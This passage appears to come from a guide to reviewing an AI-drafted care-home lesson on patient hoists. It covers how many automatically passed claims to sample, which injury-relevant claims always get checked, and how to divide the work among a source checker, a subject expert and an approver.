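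1 − (129/159 × 128/158 × 127/157 × 126/156 × 125/155 × 124/154) ≈ 72%

A larger sample is more likely to find one, but takes longer. The table assumes ten minutes per claim and a reviewer who recognizes every bad claim they read:

| Passed claims checked | Chance of finding at least one bad claim | Bad claims left, on average | Total time, including the 41 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6 | 7 hours |
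| 30 | 72% | 4.9 | 12 hours |
| 60 | 95% | 3.7 | 17 hours |
| 100 | 99.8% | 2.2 | 24 hours |
| All 159 | 100% | 0 | 33 hours |

A sample of 30 does little to clean up the lesson, because it finds only about one of the 6 bad claims on average. Its main purpose is to test whether the checker's passes are trustworthy, and even that test is weak. The chance of finding at least one bad claim is 72% if the reviewer recognizes every bad claim they read, but about 63% if they recognize only 80% of them. If the reviewer finds none, there could still be as many as 13 bad claims among the 159 (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

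The ten-minute estimate comes from Hirsch and colleagues, whose trained graduate-student annotators took about that long on average to classify a sentence from a research report, with the report and the agent's inputs in front of them. Reviewers may be faster with a claim table that shows the exact passage, or slower if they have to search a long manual. Checking 71 claims would take under five hours at the four minutes per example that Seo, Han and colleagues needed. The home should time its first ten claims and adjust the plan.

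If the sample contains a bad claim, correcting it is not enough, because one bad claim in 30 suggests about five among all 159. The home should also trace the error, check other claims from the same source or processing step, and then draw another 30 from the claims nobody has read. If that sample also contains an error, someone should read all the rest.

### Claims that someone should always check

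Random sampling is a poor way to protect against rare mistakes that could injure someone. In the care-home lesson, a person should always check these claims, even if the software passed them:

- load limits, sling sizes and any other figure that staff will act on;
- rules about who may operate the hoist, with how many people and for which residents;
- warnings, inspection intervals and emergency procedures;
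- claims on which the sources disagree;
- quiz answers that test any of these.

The reviewer should also compare the lesson's main conclusions with the full set of sources.

If 25 of the 159 passed claims are on the list, the home would check those 25, the 41 flagged claims and a random 30 of the remaining 134. Checking these 96 claims would take about 16 hours at ten minutes each. If the home can't spare that time, shortening the lesson would be better than skipping the checks that prevent injuries.

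### Three roles

Checking a source and judging a subject are different skills, so the work should be divided:

| Role | What this person decides | What this person may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source checker | Whether the cited passage supports the claim, including its conditions | An error in the source itself, such as the handbook's 250 kg |
| Subject expert | Whether the lesson is true, complete and fairly balanced | A wrong citation for a fact the expert already knows |
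| Approver | Whether the others have finished and settled their disagreements, and whether the lesson is safe to release | Anything both of the others missed |

The source checker needs patience and careful reading more than knowledge of hoists. Knowing the subject can make citation errors easier to miss. A physiotherapist who knows that the limit is 150 kg may approve the sentence without noticing that it cites the brochure.

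The expert should read the lesson from beginning to end, as a learner would. This gives the best chance of catching two pages that contradict each other, a missing emergency procedure, or an example like the one about the drink shops. The approver needs the authority to delay the lesson and ideally should not be the person who drafted it.

Two people should independently check any claim that could cause injury against its source. Hirsch and colleagues used this arrangement, with a third person to settle disagreements. Their annotators' kappa was 0.71 before the third person stepped in, so even trained readers disagreed fairly often. A small home may have to give one person two roles, but it should still have a second person check these claims.

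The home can also measure what its reviewers miss, which Kumoi and colleagues could not do. Someone other than the reviewers could add ten errors to the review copy, such as a changed figure or a deleted "if", and count how many the reviewers find. That person should keep a list of the errors and make sure none reaches the released version.

The finished lesson's label should state that a model drafted it and name the people who checked it, as Dang and Nguyen recommend. The home should log how long each review took and what changed. If the log shows that a reviewer approved 71 claims in an hour, or about 50 seconds each, the approver should send the lesson back.
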